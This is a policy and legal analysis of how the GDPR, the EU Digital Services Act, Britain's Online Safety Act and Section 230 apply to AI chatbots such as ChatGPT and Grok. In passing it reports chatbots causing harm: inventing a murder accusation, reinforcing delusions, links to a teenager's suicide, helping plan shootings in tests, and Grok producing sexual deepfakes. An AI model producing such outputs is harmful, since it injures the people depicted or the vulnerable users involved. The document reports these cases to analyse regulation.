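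EDRi had accompanied its earlier praise with a warning in *The Digital Omnibus* that serious risks remained, and it later joined noyb in opposing the restored clause. *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), from the teachers' union federation ETUCE, urged governments to reject a text that it said would let large technology companies exploit the data of students and educators. The GDPR already tells companies to give special weight to children's interests, but scraping a forum does not identify which posts children wrote.

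The main argument for the clause is legal certainty. In *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), the Brussels think tank CERRE counts it among three genuine gains in the proposal, because it removes legal uncertainty that has held back European AI development. CERRE also argues that the interests of developers and individuals sometimes coincide, for instance when a company uses personal data to reduce bias. Opinion 28/2024 and an interim ruling from Cologne give little protection to a company planning a large investment, because both would be overridden if the Court of Justice held that scraping for AI can't rest on legitimate interest. Adding the clause to the GDPR would make such a judgment much less likely, though the Court could still apply the balancing test strictly.

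In September, a group of trade associations wrote in IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that further simplification was still needed and that the package should reduce duplication between the GDPR, the AI Act and other laws. By contrast, *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 64% of 114 compliance professionals surveyed in Irish financial services opposed letting organisations develop and operate AI with personal data without first obtaining consent. The sample is small and comes from one industry, and legitimate interest already permits this practice in many cases.

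Both camps also claim to be defending Europe's economy. In noyb's view, the clause mainly benefits American companies that already hold vast amounts of European data, since few European firms have comparable data or capital. Supporters reply that Europe will never have leading technology companies if it forbids them to use data. Both sides can be right, because the clause gives everyone the same permission. That permission is worth most to whoever has the most data, but a small developer that relies on scraped text needs a clear rule more because it can't afford years of litigation. According to noyb, the Commission offered no fundamental rights assessment with its proposal, and the public debate contains little evidence on how the gains would be divided.

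The authorities already read the GDPR as allowing legitimate interest for AI, under conditions that they can adjust as the technology changes. Article 88 bis would make the permission permanent while leaving the conditions to guidance. That explains why the authorities could agree with the Commission about the law and still see no need for the clause. Their reading is weakest on Article 9, because guidance can't add an exception that legislators left out. An amendment is therefore most useful there, and the Council's exception for incidental data has a much stronger justification than Article 88 bis.

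### Parliament's position

Parliament gave the Digital Omnibus file jointly to its industry and civil liberties committees. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that their draft, published on 25 June, largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions. Other members then proposed more than 1,500 amendments.

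The two lead negotiators disagree openly. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat, said in the autumn that she could accept no compromises on data protection and could not imagine Europe becoming more competitive by hollowing out fundamental rights. Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative, wants what she calls a real deregulation agenda and is pressing for wider use of data. She has also suggested including European data in trade talks with the United States, so that American companies would at least have to pay for it.

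By early December 2026 Parliament had not adopted a position and expected to do so in February 2027. Only then can it begin negotiations with the Council and the Commission. If the proposal took the recent EU average of about 20 months, the institutions would agree in July 2027, more than four years after Italy's order. Because the GDPR is a regulation, the AI clauses would then apply without national legislation. Until they do, a developer that trains on scraped text has to rely on Opinion 28/2024 for its legal basis and hope that other courts follow the Cologne court on sensitive data.

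## The EU Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (VLOSE) under the Digital Services Act (DSA), making it the first chatbot subject to the Act's strictest duties. Legislators did not amend the Act to allow this. Unlike the data protection board's opinion on AI training, the Commission's decision binds a company directly. Its validity depends on whether a chatbot fits a definition that legislators wrote for services like Google Search.

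### Intermediaries and the 45 million threshold

The DSA covers intermediary services, which Article 3(g) divides into three categories. A mere conduit, such as an internet access provider, transmits information. A caching service stores it briefly to speed up its delivery. A hosting service stores information that users provide, at their request. An online platform is a hosting service that also spreads the information to the public, as social networks and marketplaces do. The Act also defines search engines as intermediary services but does not place them in any of the three categories.

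Every intermediary has some basic duties, and hosts and platforms have more. Platforms and search engines must publish their average number of monthly EU users every six months. Once a service reaches 45 million users, about a tenth of the EU's population, the Commission can designate it as very large. The Commission must adjust this threshold by delegated act if the population changes by at least 5% from its 2020 level, but the Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) reports growth of only 2.7 million people.

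| Extra duty | What a VLOSE must do |
| --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | Assess systemic risks every year, and before launching any function likely to affect them critically |
| Mitigation | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks |
| Audit | Undergo an independent audit every year |
| Researcher access | Give vetted researchers data for studying systemic risks, and let other researchers use what is public on its interface |
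| Advertising archive | Publish each advert with its advertiser, targeting and reach, and keep it up for a year after it last ran |

The systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. A company that neglects these duties can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The duties suit a chatbot better than a detailed content rule would, because OpenAI chooses its own measures and the Commission judges whether they are good enough.

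### Does a chatbot fit Article 3(j)?

Article 3(j), which Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes in full, first requires an "intermediary service". This condition is harder to meet than the rest of the definition.

The service must let users "input queries" on any subject, by "a keyword, voice request, phrase or other input". A question to ChatGPT is plainly a query. Many prompts, such as a request to shorten a cover letter, are not, but the definition only requires that the service allow queries.

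The queries must serve to search, "in principle, all websites". ChatGPT failed this condition in November 2022, when it answered only from its model's weights. OpenAI added a search function in October 2024, which draws on outside search providers and on material from OpenAI's partners. Some publishers block it, but Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, point out that "in principle" leaves room for such gaps, since Google indexes only about 400 billion of the web's trillions of documents. A hotel chain's chatbot that searches only the chain's own site would not qualify. (Britain's Online Safety Act has a lower bar, because searching some websites is enough.)

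Finally, the service must return results, "in any format", that contain information on what the user asked about. This condition does not require a list of links, so a paragraph of prose meets it.

EU legislators endorsed this reading in June 2024, much as they endorsed the use of the data mining exception for training. Under Recital 119 of the AI Act, a chatbot may count as an online search engine if it searches, in principle, all websites, combines the results with its existing knowledge and generates a single answer. A recital in one law cannot change a definition in another, but it is good evidence of how the legislators understood the Digital Services Act twenty months after they signed it.

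#### The intermediary problem

An intermediary handles other people's information. Philipp Hacker and two colleagues argued in 2023 that a language model cannot be a hosting service, because the model produces the text, not the user. They relied on a 2011 judgment about eBay, in which the Court of Justice held that a host can lose its protected status by giving up its neutral position, for instance by promoting its users' offers, which is a less active role than writing the text.

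Lorente and Gardhouse concede that ChatGPT's output does not meet the definition of hosting, and turn to the input. OpenAI stores the prompts that users provide so that they can continue a conversation or return to it later. Lorente and Gardhouse also point to custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and files and can make public. They conclude that ChatGPT is a host, and that it is also an online platform in the case of public custom GPTs.

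Custom GPTs are a sound reason to class ChatGPT as a host, but saved prompts are a weak one, because almost any online tool that saves what people type would then be a host too. The risks that worry regulators also come mainly from ChatGPT's answers.

A better argument starts from the websites. Article 3(b), reproduced in EdLaw's *Subject matter, scope and definitions*, counts anyone who uses a service "for the purposes of seeking information or making it accessible" as a recipient. A website owner who admits a search engine's crawler is arguably using the engine to make her pages accessible, with the engine acting as an intermediary between her and the person searching. ChatGPT does the same when it searches the web and cites her page, although it rewrites what it finds, as Google now does in the AI summaries above its links. But when ChatGPT answers from its weights alone, it isn't connecting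 the user to a website owner, and it is difficult to say whose information it is passing on.

### From the 2023 proposal to the designation

In 2023, when OpenAI was about to give ChatGPT access to the web, Mathias Vermeulen and Laureline Lemoine of the consultancy AWO proposed that the Commission could treat it as a very large search engine. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), they recall that the Commission, and OpenAI in its own transparency reports, have applied the Act's general duties for search engines to ChatGPT since 2024. OpenAI therefore began to publish user numbers for its search function, under a rule that binds only platforms and search engines. This made it harder for the company to argue later that it ran neither.

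| Period ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
| --- | --- |
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The first two figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* and the last from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. For comparison, Google has declared 364 million users for Google Search, and Microsoft has declared 119 million for Bing.

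OpenAI published a figure of 120.4 million monthly users on 22 October 2025. Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* reported the Commission's view that large AI models could fall under the Act if a company built them into another service. A month later, the Commission went further in its report on Article 33, accepting that AI systems may themselves provide intermediary services, including as search engines. According to Agence Europe, the Commission aimed to decide on ChatGPT in the first quarter of 2026, but it missed that target by five months. In April, when OpenAI reported 159.1 million users, a spokesman still said that the Commission had to analyse language models "case-by-case".

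The Commission can move much faster when a service's category is clear. The online shop Shein reported 108 million users in February 2024, and the Commission designated it a very large platform two months later. Designating ChatGPT took ten months from its first figure above the threshold. Pressure from Washington over EU fines on American companies may have added to the delay, but the difficulty of classifying a chatbot is enough to explain it.

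The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027", to comply with the extra duties. Some news reports put the deadline at the end of November or December. The Commission will supervise OpenAI together with Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because OpenAI's European subsidiary is in Dublin.

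### What "hybrid service" leaves unsettled

The Commission publicly explained in two sentences why it considers ChatGPT a search engine. It said that ChatGPT responds to prompts, "including by searching the web", and is "hence" a hybrid service that qualifies. The press release does not discuss the intermediary condition.

The Act already covers mixed services. The online fashion shop Zalando sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court upheld its designation as a very large platform. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its private messages, and WhatsApp for its public Channels. The parts of those services are fairly easy to tell apart. ChatGPT can combine a fact from a website with one from its weights in a single sentence, and it can search without being asked, so users may not know which part of the service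 they are using.

If a voter in Ghent asks an AI tool about a local election, how far the DSA covers the answers depends on which tool she uses and whether it looks anything up.

| Request | Position under the DSA |
| --- | --- |
| She asks ChatGPT who is standing, and it searches the web | The extra duties apply |
| She asks ChatGPT whom to vote for, and it answers without searching | Unsettled |
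| She asks a public custom GPT that another user made | Arguably an online platform, but the Commission has not designated it as one |
| She asks a rival chatbot that has web search and 5 million EU users | A search engine with general duties only |
| She asks a chatbot that cannot search | Probably not a search engine at all |

*Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the designation leaves ChatGPT's conversations largely uncovered. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may still be covered, because Article 34(1) requires OpenAI to assess risks from the design of its service and its "related systems". The Commission also claims power to investigate "any related system". The argument is reasonable, since the same model writes both search answers and chat replies, and a flaw in one will often appear in the other. But it works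 best for risks that also arise in search. Lorente and Gardhouse cite cases of a chatbot reinforcing a user's delusions and of a 14-year-old boy's suicide after a long attachment to a chatbot character, and neither has much to do with searching the web.

Chatbots without search may fall outside the Act's definition of a search engine, however many people use them. A model that learned from old copies of web pages does not search websites when it answers, and the rule for counting a search engine's users refers to people who have seen indexed information. Lorente and Gardhouse argue for including these chatbots because a model stores and retrieves knowledge in a way that resembles looking things up in an index, but this stretches the text too far.

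The method of counting users hardly matters for ChatGPT, which is far above the threshold, but it could determine whether a smaller rival exceeds it. If 60 million Europeans used a chatbot each month and 30 million of them used its search function, the chatbot would be below the threshold by OpenAI's method and above it by Lorente and Gardhouse's.

The Act also covers some chatbots because they are part of a service that is already very large. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is using the Act's researcher access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Neither case required a decision on whether a chatbot is a search engine.

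#### Illegal answers that nobody uploaded

The DSA keeps the older EU safe harbour rule, under which a host is not liable for illegal material stored by a user unless it knows about the material and fails to act. People report the material and the host takes it down, and OpenAI has a form for such reports. But no third party supplied ChatGPT's false murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, and deleting one answer does not stop the model from generating the story again.

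Stan argues that classifying ChatGPT as a platform would have suggested that its output is third-party material, giving OpenAI a claim to safe harbour. The search engine label weakens that claim but does not rule it out, because search engines are also intermediaries. During the negotiations, the Council wanted to give them the liability protection of caching services, though the final text does not list them in that category. OpenAI would have a fair argument for protection when ChatGPT repeats a defamatory sentence from a website, but a very poor one when the model invents the sentence. The Munich ruling on song lyrics supports holding OpenAI responsible for what its model writes.

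It is also unclear how the risk duties apply to such output. They cover the "dissemination" of illegal content, but a chatbot writes each answer, such as instructions for a fraud, for one person who may never share it. The better view is that millions of separate answers can spread illegal content as widely as a single post can, but no court has ruled on the question.

### The dispute over a functional reading

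The Commission classified ChatGPT by what it does rather than how it works. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had urged this six months earlier, arguing that leaving ChatGPT out would put form above function. People increasingly read a chatbot's answer instead of visiting the sources, and the article cites research that chatbots send 95.7% fewer clicks to websites than traditional search. If the definition covered only lists of links, a company could escape the Act's strictest duties by summarising the pages it found. The words "any format" suggest legislators wanted to prevent this.

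Opponents of a functional reading can reply that a regulator must still keep to the definition of an intermediary, which even a dangerous service may not meet. The Verfassungsblog article treats systemic risk as a reason to interpret the law broadly, but designation depends on the type of service and its number of users, and the risk assessment comes afterwards. Companies also need to be able to predict which rules apply to them because compliance is expensive, with estimates for one large platform ranging from $150 million to €260 million a year.

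Both arguments are right about different parts of ChatGPT. The functional reading is persuasive for answers based on a web search, where it closely follows the wording of Article 3(j). It is much weaker for other answers, where its supporters have to treat using what the model learned in training as a search of the web.

### Compliance and possible challenges

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was preparing to meet the additional requirements, in a report that The Irish Times ran as *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*. The figure of 185.6 million users that OpenAI published in the autumn fulfils an older duty, not one of the new ones. The public may notice the advertising archive first, because OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in 31 European countries in August.

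Amazon and Zalando challenged their designations in court. As of early December 2026, no challenge from OpenAI was public. Companies normally have two months and ten days from notification to file, so the deadline has probably passed, but the General Court takes some weeks to announce new cases. OpenAI could still dispute the Commission's reading of "intermediary service" if the Commission fined it.

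If the Commission moves at the pace it did with Temu, a first fine for OpenAI would come in the summer of 2028, almost four years after the company added search to ChatGPT. The Commission designated Temu, an online marketplace, in May 2024 and fined it €200 million two years later for an inadequate risk assessment.

The classification may also matter under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology companies, which has a category for search engines but none for generative AI. In July 2026 the Commission decided that chatbots with search functions can obtain Google's search data if they meet the law's definition of a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the Commission might eventually regulate ChatGPT as a gatekeeper, though the test for that is stricter.

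The Commission must evaluate the whole DSA by 17 November 2027. In its 2025 report, it found the existing definitions adequate but added that advances in generative AI might force it to reconsider. If it proposed an amendment on that date and the process took the recent average time for EU laws, Parliament and the Council would agree on it in the summer of 2029.

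## Britain's Online Safety Act and AI chatbots

The European Commission brought ChatGPT under an older law by reading one definition broadly. Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, at first read its own law broadly too. But in February 2026, during a scandal over sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, Ofcom announced that it could not investigate the illegal images produced by the standalone Grok service. Within three months Parliament gave ministers power to amend the Act for AI, but they had not used it by the autumn.

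### An Act about what users show each other

The Act became law on 26 October 2023, almost eleven months after ChatGPT's release, but its design goes back to a 2019 government white paper that proposed a duty of care for online platforms.

Woodhouse's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, names two main groups of regulated services. User-to-user services, such as social networks and dating apps, let people post things for others to see. Search services let people search more than one website or database. Both must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures against it and give people an easy way to report it. If children are likely to use them, they also have duties about content that is legal but harmful to children. A service that publishes pornography must also check its visitors' ages. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10%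 of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Even when a service is in scope, its duties cover only some of its content. According to *Grokking the Online Safety Act* (Rei-Anderson, 2026), the illegal content duties apply to content that another user may encounter on a user-to-user service, or that people may encounter in the results of a search service. These conditions suit a law about how harmful material spreads, but a chatbot writes each answer for one person, and most of what it writes meets neither condition.

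### Three chatbots and one harmful reply

The Online Safety Act classes instructions for an eating disorder as harmful to children. A chatbot might give such instructions to a 14-year-old who says she wants to stop eating without her parents noticing. Whether the Act requires the provider to do anything about that reply depends on how the chatbot works.

| How the chatbot works | Does the Act cover the service? | Does it cover the reply? |
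| --- | --- | --- |
| It answers one user at a time from its model alone | No, unless it can generate pornography | No |
| It can search the web | Yes, as a search service | Only if the tricks come from search results |
| It hosts characters that users publish for each other | Yes, as a user-to-user service | Yes, according to Ofcom in 2024, but the Act's wording makes this doubtful |

The provider of the standalone chatbot owes the girl nothing under the Act, however many children use it.

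If the chatbot can search, it may have found the tricks on a forum and quoted them. Ofcom treats such live results as search content. Rei-Anderson is less sure, because the Act defines search results as content presented "in response to a search request made by the user", and here the software decides what to look up. Ofcom's reading is more natural, since the girl's question triggers the search. But if the model wrote the tricks from what it had learned in training, they never appeared in search results.

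On a site where users invent characters, someone might publish a strict diet coach that anyone can talk to. Other users can clearly encounter the coach's name, picture and description. But its replies to a girl using the site appear in a conversation that nobody else can open, so Rei-Anderson thinks they would probably fall outside the Act's definition of user-generated content.

In July 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) stated in *Growing up in the online world* that the Online Safety Act already covers the majority of the chatbots that children use most. That is true of the services, but it does not follow that the Act covers what those chatbots write when they neither search nor let users share the result.

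### Ofcom's letter and its later statement

Ofcom first set out its position in November 2024, after two cases alarmed the public. In one, an American teenager died after forming a relationship with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. In the other, users of a chatbot platform created "virtual clones" of Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, two British teenagers who had died.

Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) listed the ways a chatbot could come under the Act. A service is user-to-user if it has group chats in which several people talk to the same bot, or a library of characters that users have made. A tool that delivers live results from several websites is a search service. The letter went furthest on user-made characters, treating any text, image or video they produce as user-generated content. Ofcom urged companies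 to prepare for the first duties, which would begin to take effect the following month.

Ofcom's reading is partly defensible, because a character's creator writes instructions that shape every reply, and thousands of users may receive similar replies. But the Act's test is whether another user may encounter the content itself, and no other user sees a private reply. No court has ruled on the question, and Ofcom's letter does not bind the courts.

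Thirteen months later, Ofcom listed the ways out. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), an explainer published on 18 December, stated that the Act does not regulate a chatbot that meets three conditions:

- People can interact only with the chatbot, not with other users.
- It does not search multiple websites or databases when it replies.
- It cannot generate pornographic content.

The explainer appeared before the Grok scandal, so Ofcom did not invent this test to avoid a difficult case. Ofcom also did not withdraw the 2024 letter, which the explainer cites as a source of more detail.

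On 3 February 2026 Ofcom repeated the test and added a limit on content. Ofcom (2026) explained that even when a chatbot is in scope, the Act generally does not cover images it makes without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with each other. A footnote excludes one-to-one conversations from the main duties on the same basis. This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 letter's claim about user-made characters, since the footnote apparently excludes the girl's one-to-one conversation with the diet coach, which the letter covers.

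### Grok on X and Grok on its own

xAI offers its chatbot Grok as a separate service and through an account on the social network X. In early January 2026, reports described people using that account to create and share sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. On 15 January, Ofcom reported that X had said it was now preventing the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January, and Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, followed on 3 February.

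Ofcom could investigate X because X is a user-to-user service and other users could see the images on it. It also considered investigating xAI over the standalone service, but concluded that the Act gave it no power over the creation of illegal images there. It could examine only whether xAI kept children away from a tool that can produce pornography.

If a man gives Grok a photograph of a colleague and asks it to undress her, he breaks the law whether he uses X or the separate app, because creating such an image without her consent has been a crime since 6 February 2026. On X, the company must also take proportionate measures to stop other people from encountering the image. In the app, xAI's only duty under the Online Safety Act is to check that the man is an adult, which does not protect the woman.

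X changed Grok within ten days of Ofcom's first contact. The Act may have contributed, but the story had drawn worldwide attention and X was not responding to any finding. The investigation has moved slowly. In February Ofcom announced a behavioural audit, in which its researchers would test X and Grok using Ofcom-managed accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert. By 14 October, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still recorded no provisional finding. Ofcom had discovered that accounts without a completed age check could reach some pornography on X in certain conditions. X fixed this at once, and Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content.

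### Two amendments in the House of Lords

On 16 February 2026 the Prime Minister announced that the government would close what ministers called a loophole. As Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) explains, the plan was to bring all chatbot providers under the Act's illegal content duties. Ministers did not need a new bill because the Crime and Policing Bill was already going through the Lords. They drafted an amendment to it that would let them change the Online Safety Act later by regulation.

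Beeban Kidron, who had led the Lords' campaign for transparency about AI training data, wanted Parliament to act directly and proposed amendments that would have made it a crime to supply certain chatbots. One amendment, which appears in full in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), the record for 18 March, would have made it an offence to make available a chatbot that promotes terrorism, suggests tactics or targets for violence, or threatens national security. Supplying a chatbot without assessing these risks, or without mitigating any that were identified, would also have been a crime. The maximum sentence would have been five years in prison.

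Kidron argued that the existing system left families with nobody to turn to. Ofcom has no duty to deal with individual complaints, and the police do not treat a chatbot as a person, so they have no perpetrator to pursue. She told the House about Sewell Setzer, the American teenager whose death had helped prompt Ofcom's letter, and whose parents had visited Parliament two weeks earlier. She also cited tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which eight out of ten chatbots would help plan a shooting.

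Kidron's proposed offence would have been difficult to apply. The clause on terrorism and security does not mention what the supplier knew or intended. Developers cannot guarantee that a general model will never produce a forbidden answer, so on a literal reading every large provider would have risked prosecution. She accepted that the text needed work and offered to improve it with the government.

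On 18 March the Lords agreed to the government's amendment by 83 votes to 64, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) notes that they approved Kidron's offences on the same day. The bill went back to the Commons with two competing approaches to the same problem. In April the Commons rejected the offences and offered a report on the government's progress instead. On 16 April Kidron asked the Lords to insist on them, but the Lords refused by 121 votes to 115, according to UK Parliament, and the offences were dropped. The bill became law on 29 April, ten weeks after the Prime Minister's announcement.

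### What the Crime and Policing Act does

Lawyers have published conflicting accounts of the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a new criminal offence of developing or supplying chatbots that generate certain content, and an amendment to section 216 of the Online Safety Act. Wiggin describes the Act similarly. Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* (2026) instead describes it as giving ministers powers they may use later.

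The vote of 16 April and the text of the Act support the last account. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* leaves section 216 unchanged and inserts section 216A after it. Clyde & Co and Wiggin seem to describe the bill as it stood between 18 March and 16 April.

The Act created some offences about AI tools, which may have added to the confusion. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026) explains that they target generators of intimate images and of child sexual abuse material (the EU has since banned "nudifier" systems through its AI Act). The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes the child abuse offence as covering models optimised to make such material. A general chatbot does not fit that description merely because a user has tricked it into giving one illegal answer.

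Section 216A imposes no duties itself, but it lets the Secretary of State amend "any provision" of the Online Safety Act to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences, such as terrorism and child sexual abuse. An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, in whole or in part. The definition does not require interaction between users or a search function, so it covers the standalone Grok service and every other chatbot currently outside the Act. It also covers a shop's customer service bot, which is why the section lets ministers exempt particular kinds of service.

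Ministers can apply the existing illegal content duties to AI services or write similar ones. They can give Ofcom the same powers to demand information and impose fines that it has over social networks, and extend the rules to foreign providers with links to the United Kingdom. They can also change the Act's definitions, except that of harm.

Section 249 contains the concession the government offered in place of Kidron's offences. Ministers must either lay draft regulations before Parliament or report on their progress by 31 December 2026.

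### What ministers plan to do about children

Section 216A deals only with illegal content, but many complaints about chatbots and children concern conversations that break no law. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 partly fills this gap. Its section 70 adds section 214A to the Online Safety Act. Section 214A lets ministers require internet services to keep children out, or to restrict their access to particular features, to protect them from a risk of harm. The harm does not have to involve illegal content, and the restrictions can include limits on how long or at what times of day a child uses a service.

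Ministers may use section 216A, but section 214A requires them to make the provision they consider appropriate after a national consultation on children's lives online. The consultation closed in May with 116,211 responses. DSIT published its first decisions in June and more in July. Services whose main purpose is to provide sexual relationships with a chatbot will have to exclude everyone under 18. General chatbots will stay open to children, but users will have to prove that they are adults before using sexually explicit features. All chatbots, except those typically used in business or customer service, will have to impose regular breaks on children.

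DSIT has not yet resolved how providers would apply the planned breaks only to under-18s. They would need to know which users are under 18, but the government has promised not to put general chatbots behind an age check. Providers might estimate ages from the way people write, or impose breaks on everybody. The government has left the detailed definitions to the regulations and will ask experts how long and how frequent the breaks should be.

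| | Section 216A | Section 214A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm it addresses | Illegal AI-generated content and serious crime | Any risk of harm to children |
| Main tool | Duties on providers | Limits on children's access |
| Plans for chatbots | Illegal content duties for every chatbot | No sexual content for under-18s, and mandatory breaks |
| Timetable | Draft regulations or a progress report by the end of 2026 | Further regulations by July 2027 |

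In its October briefing, the House of Commons Library still described the Act as covering user-to-user and search services, and the first regulations under the new powers will not change this. In *UK online safety update* (2026), Lewis Silkin expects ministers to lay them before Parliament in December, to ban social media for under-16s from spring 2027. The government intends to introduce its other regulations within a year of the July document. If it meets that deadline for chatbots, the rules will arrive about a year and a half after the Grok scandal. In *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), Ofcom found that eight in ten British children use AI chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults.

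These plans would still do little for the girl who wants to stop eating. A list of tricks may be harmful but legal, and section 216A would then not apply. A mandatory break would interrupt the conversation but leave the list on her screen. DSIT has promised stronger action on harmful mental health advice and has not ruled out banning children from some chatbots, but it has not yet proposed a specific rule.

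### Do duties about spreading content suit a private conversation?

Rei-Anderson objects to the word "loophole" because it suggests that a wider definition would solve the problem. In his view, the whole Act is built to limit the spread of content. A user-to-user service must consider how "easily, quickly and widely" content may spread on it, and an image that one person makes in private has not spread. Services must also take account of their algorithms, but the Act does not define the word, which appears in it 22 times. It probably refers to the software that chooses what people see, and it is unclear whether it includes a language model that writes the content.

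Rei-Anderson also sees practical difficulties. A chatbot's replies are unpredictable, so the methods platforms use to assess the risk of users' posts may not work for them. A conversation can harm somebody even if no single message in it is illegal. If providers had to look for illegal content in private chats, they might end up monitoring everyone's. A site such as Hugging Face, where people download model files, might have to examine every model it hosts. He points out that data protection law already offers another route, which the Information Commissioner's Office is taking against X and xAI.

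Section 216A lets ministers write duties "corresponding or similar" to the existing ones, without having to copy them, and treat different kinds of AI service differently. They can also act to prevent people from using AI services for serious crimes, whether or not any content spreads. A site that only offers model files for download arguably generates nothing itself, and ministers could exempt it if it did.

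A chatbot provider is also better placed than a social network to prevent illegal content. X has to find illegal pictures among posts that users have uploaded, whereas xAI runs the software that makes the pictures and can train it to refuse, or block the request, before any picture exists. X's changes to Grok in January show that a provider can do this quickly. These filters process what people type, but the company need not store conversations or have staff read them. The privacy objection is stronger against a duty to detect and report suspicious users.

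Much therefore depends on whether Ofcom would enforce a duty to prevent illegal content or concentrate on removing it. Removal achieves very little when the only person who will ever see a generated picture has already saved it, though it works for a post that thousands of people may yet see.

On 3 November 2026, four people who helped to shape the Act discussed Ofcom's approach before the Lords Communications and Digital Committee. Their evidence, in the uncorrected transcript *The Online Safety Act* (2026), concerned the Act as a whole but bears directly on how it applies to chatbots. Sir Jeremy Wright, the minister responsible for the 2019 white paper, defended the decision to impose broad duties, saying that a list of dos and don'ts "becomes out of date almost as soon as you have finished writing it". Lorna Woods, a law professor whose work lay behind the duty of care, agreed that broad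 duties help a law to last, because companies have to examine whatever they are developing.

The Online Safety Act's application to chatbots only partly supports the case for technology-neutral drafting. Its broad duties might well have suited chatbots, but its narrow scope definitions excluded most of them. Technology-neutral duties are of little use if the scope definitions are written around the services of 2019.

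Woods also noticed that Ofcom's codes of practice concentrate on measures the Act names, such as takedown systems and age checks. She had expected the regulator to go further without an explicit instruction. Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee that examined the draft bill, was more critical. He said Ofcom had told the committee in writing that platforms have no obligation to look proactively for illegal content, although the Act requires them to prevent people from encountering it. Wright also thought the Act allowed more action than Ofcom was prepared to take.

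All of them helped shape the Act and may prefer to blame the regulator for its results. Ofcom's own summary of X's duties does include taking proportionate measures to keep people from encountering the most serious illegal content, so the dispute is over how much effort this requires. Even so, if ministers simply apply the existing duties to chatbots under section 216A, Ofcom may again focus on reporting and takedown, which do the least good. The regulations should expressly require providers to take reasonable steps to stop their own software from generating illegal material.

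### A minister's power to rewrite the Act

Kidron also objected to who would write the new rules. She told the Lords that the Act had taken years of debate and consultation, and that the government wanted one person in one department to be able to change all of it. She said officials had told her that they intended to narrow the bill's definition when they wrote the regulations, and could not guarantee that the final rules would cover generative AI or search. Her complaints that the power was too broad and that it did too little are compatible, because a minister could use it to change almost anything about illegal AI content or could leave the Act as it was.

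The government replied mainly that it needed to act quickly. SWGfL, an online safety charity, reported that ministers wanted to act "within months" on evidence of new harms to children, without waiting for a new Act each time technology changed. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister in the Lords, added that the government would consult on its proposals and that the House could reject them.

The argument about speed is the weaker reply so far, because Parliament created the power in ten weeks but ministers had still not used it half a year later. A definition that covers Grok, a homework tutor and a bank's help desk does take time to write, and ministers would have to correct a poor one with further regulations. Kidron's offences would have taken effect without this second stage, but prosecutors would have had to work out which chatbots the offences covered.

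Hanson's promise of a vote is worth more, though less than a debate on a bill, because Parliament can almost never amend regulations. If peers and MPs rejected the chatbot rules as too weak, the standalone services would have no duties on illegal content. Members who agree with Kidron would therefore have good reason to vote for regulations they consider inadequate.

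## Section 230 and AI-generated content in the United States

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, shields websites from liability for what their users post. The US Congress has not amended it for AI, whereas Britain's Parliament gave ministers power to change the Online Safety Act for AI after the Grok scandal. No US agency issues binding interpretations of Section 230 either, so no regulator can extend it with a single ruling, the way one extended the robocall law to cloned voices in 2024. Judges therefore have to decide, one lawsuit at a time, whether the immunity covers text and pictures that a company's own software creates. By early December 2026 they had answered only the easier parts of that question.

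### What Congress protected in 1996

In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because it moderated its message boards. Other companies could have avoided that risk by not moderating, which Congress did not want. Section 230 lets a service leave a user's post up without becoming liable for it, and lets it take posts down in good faith.

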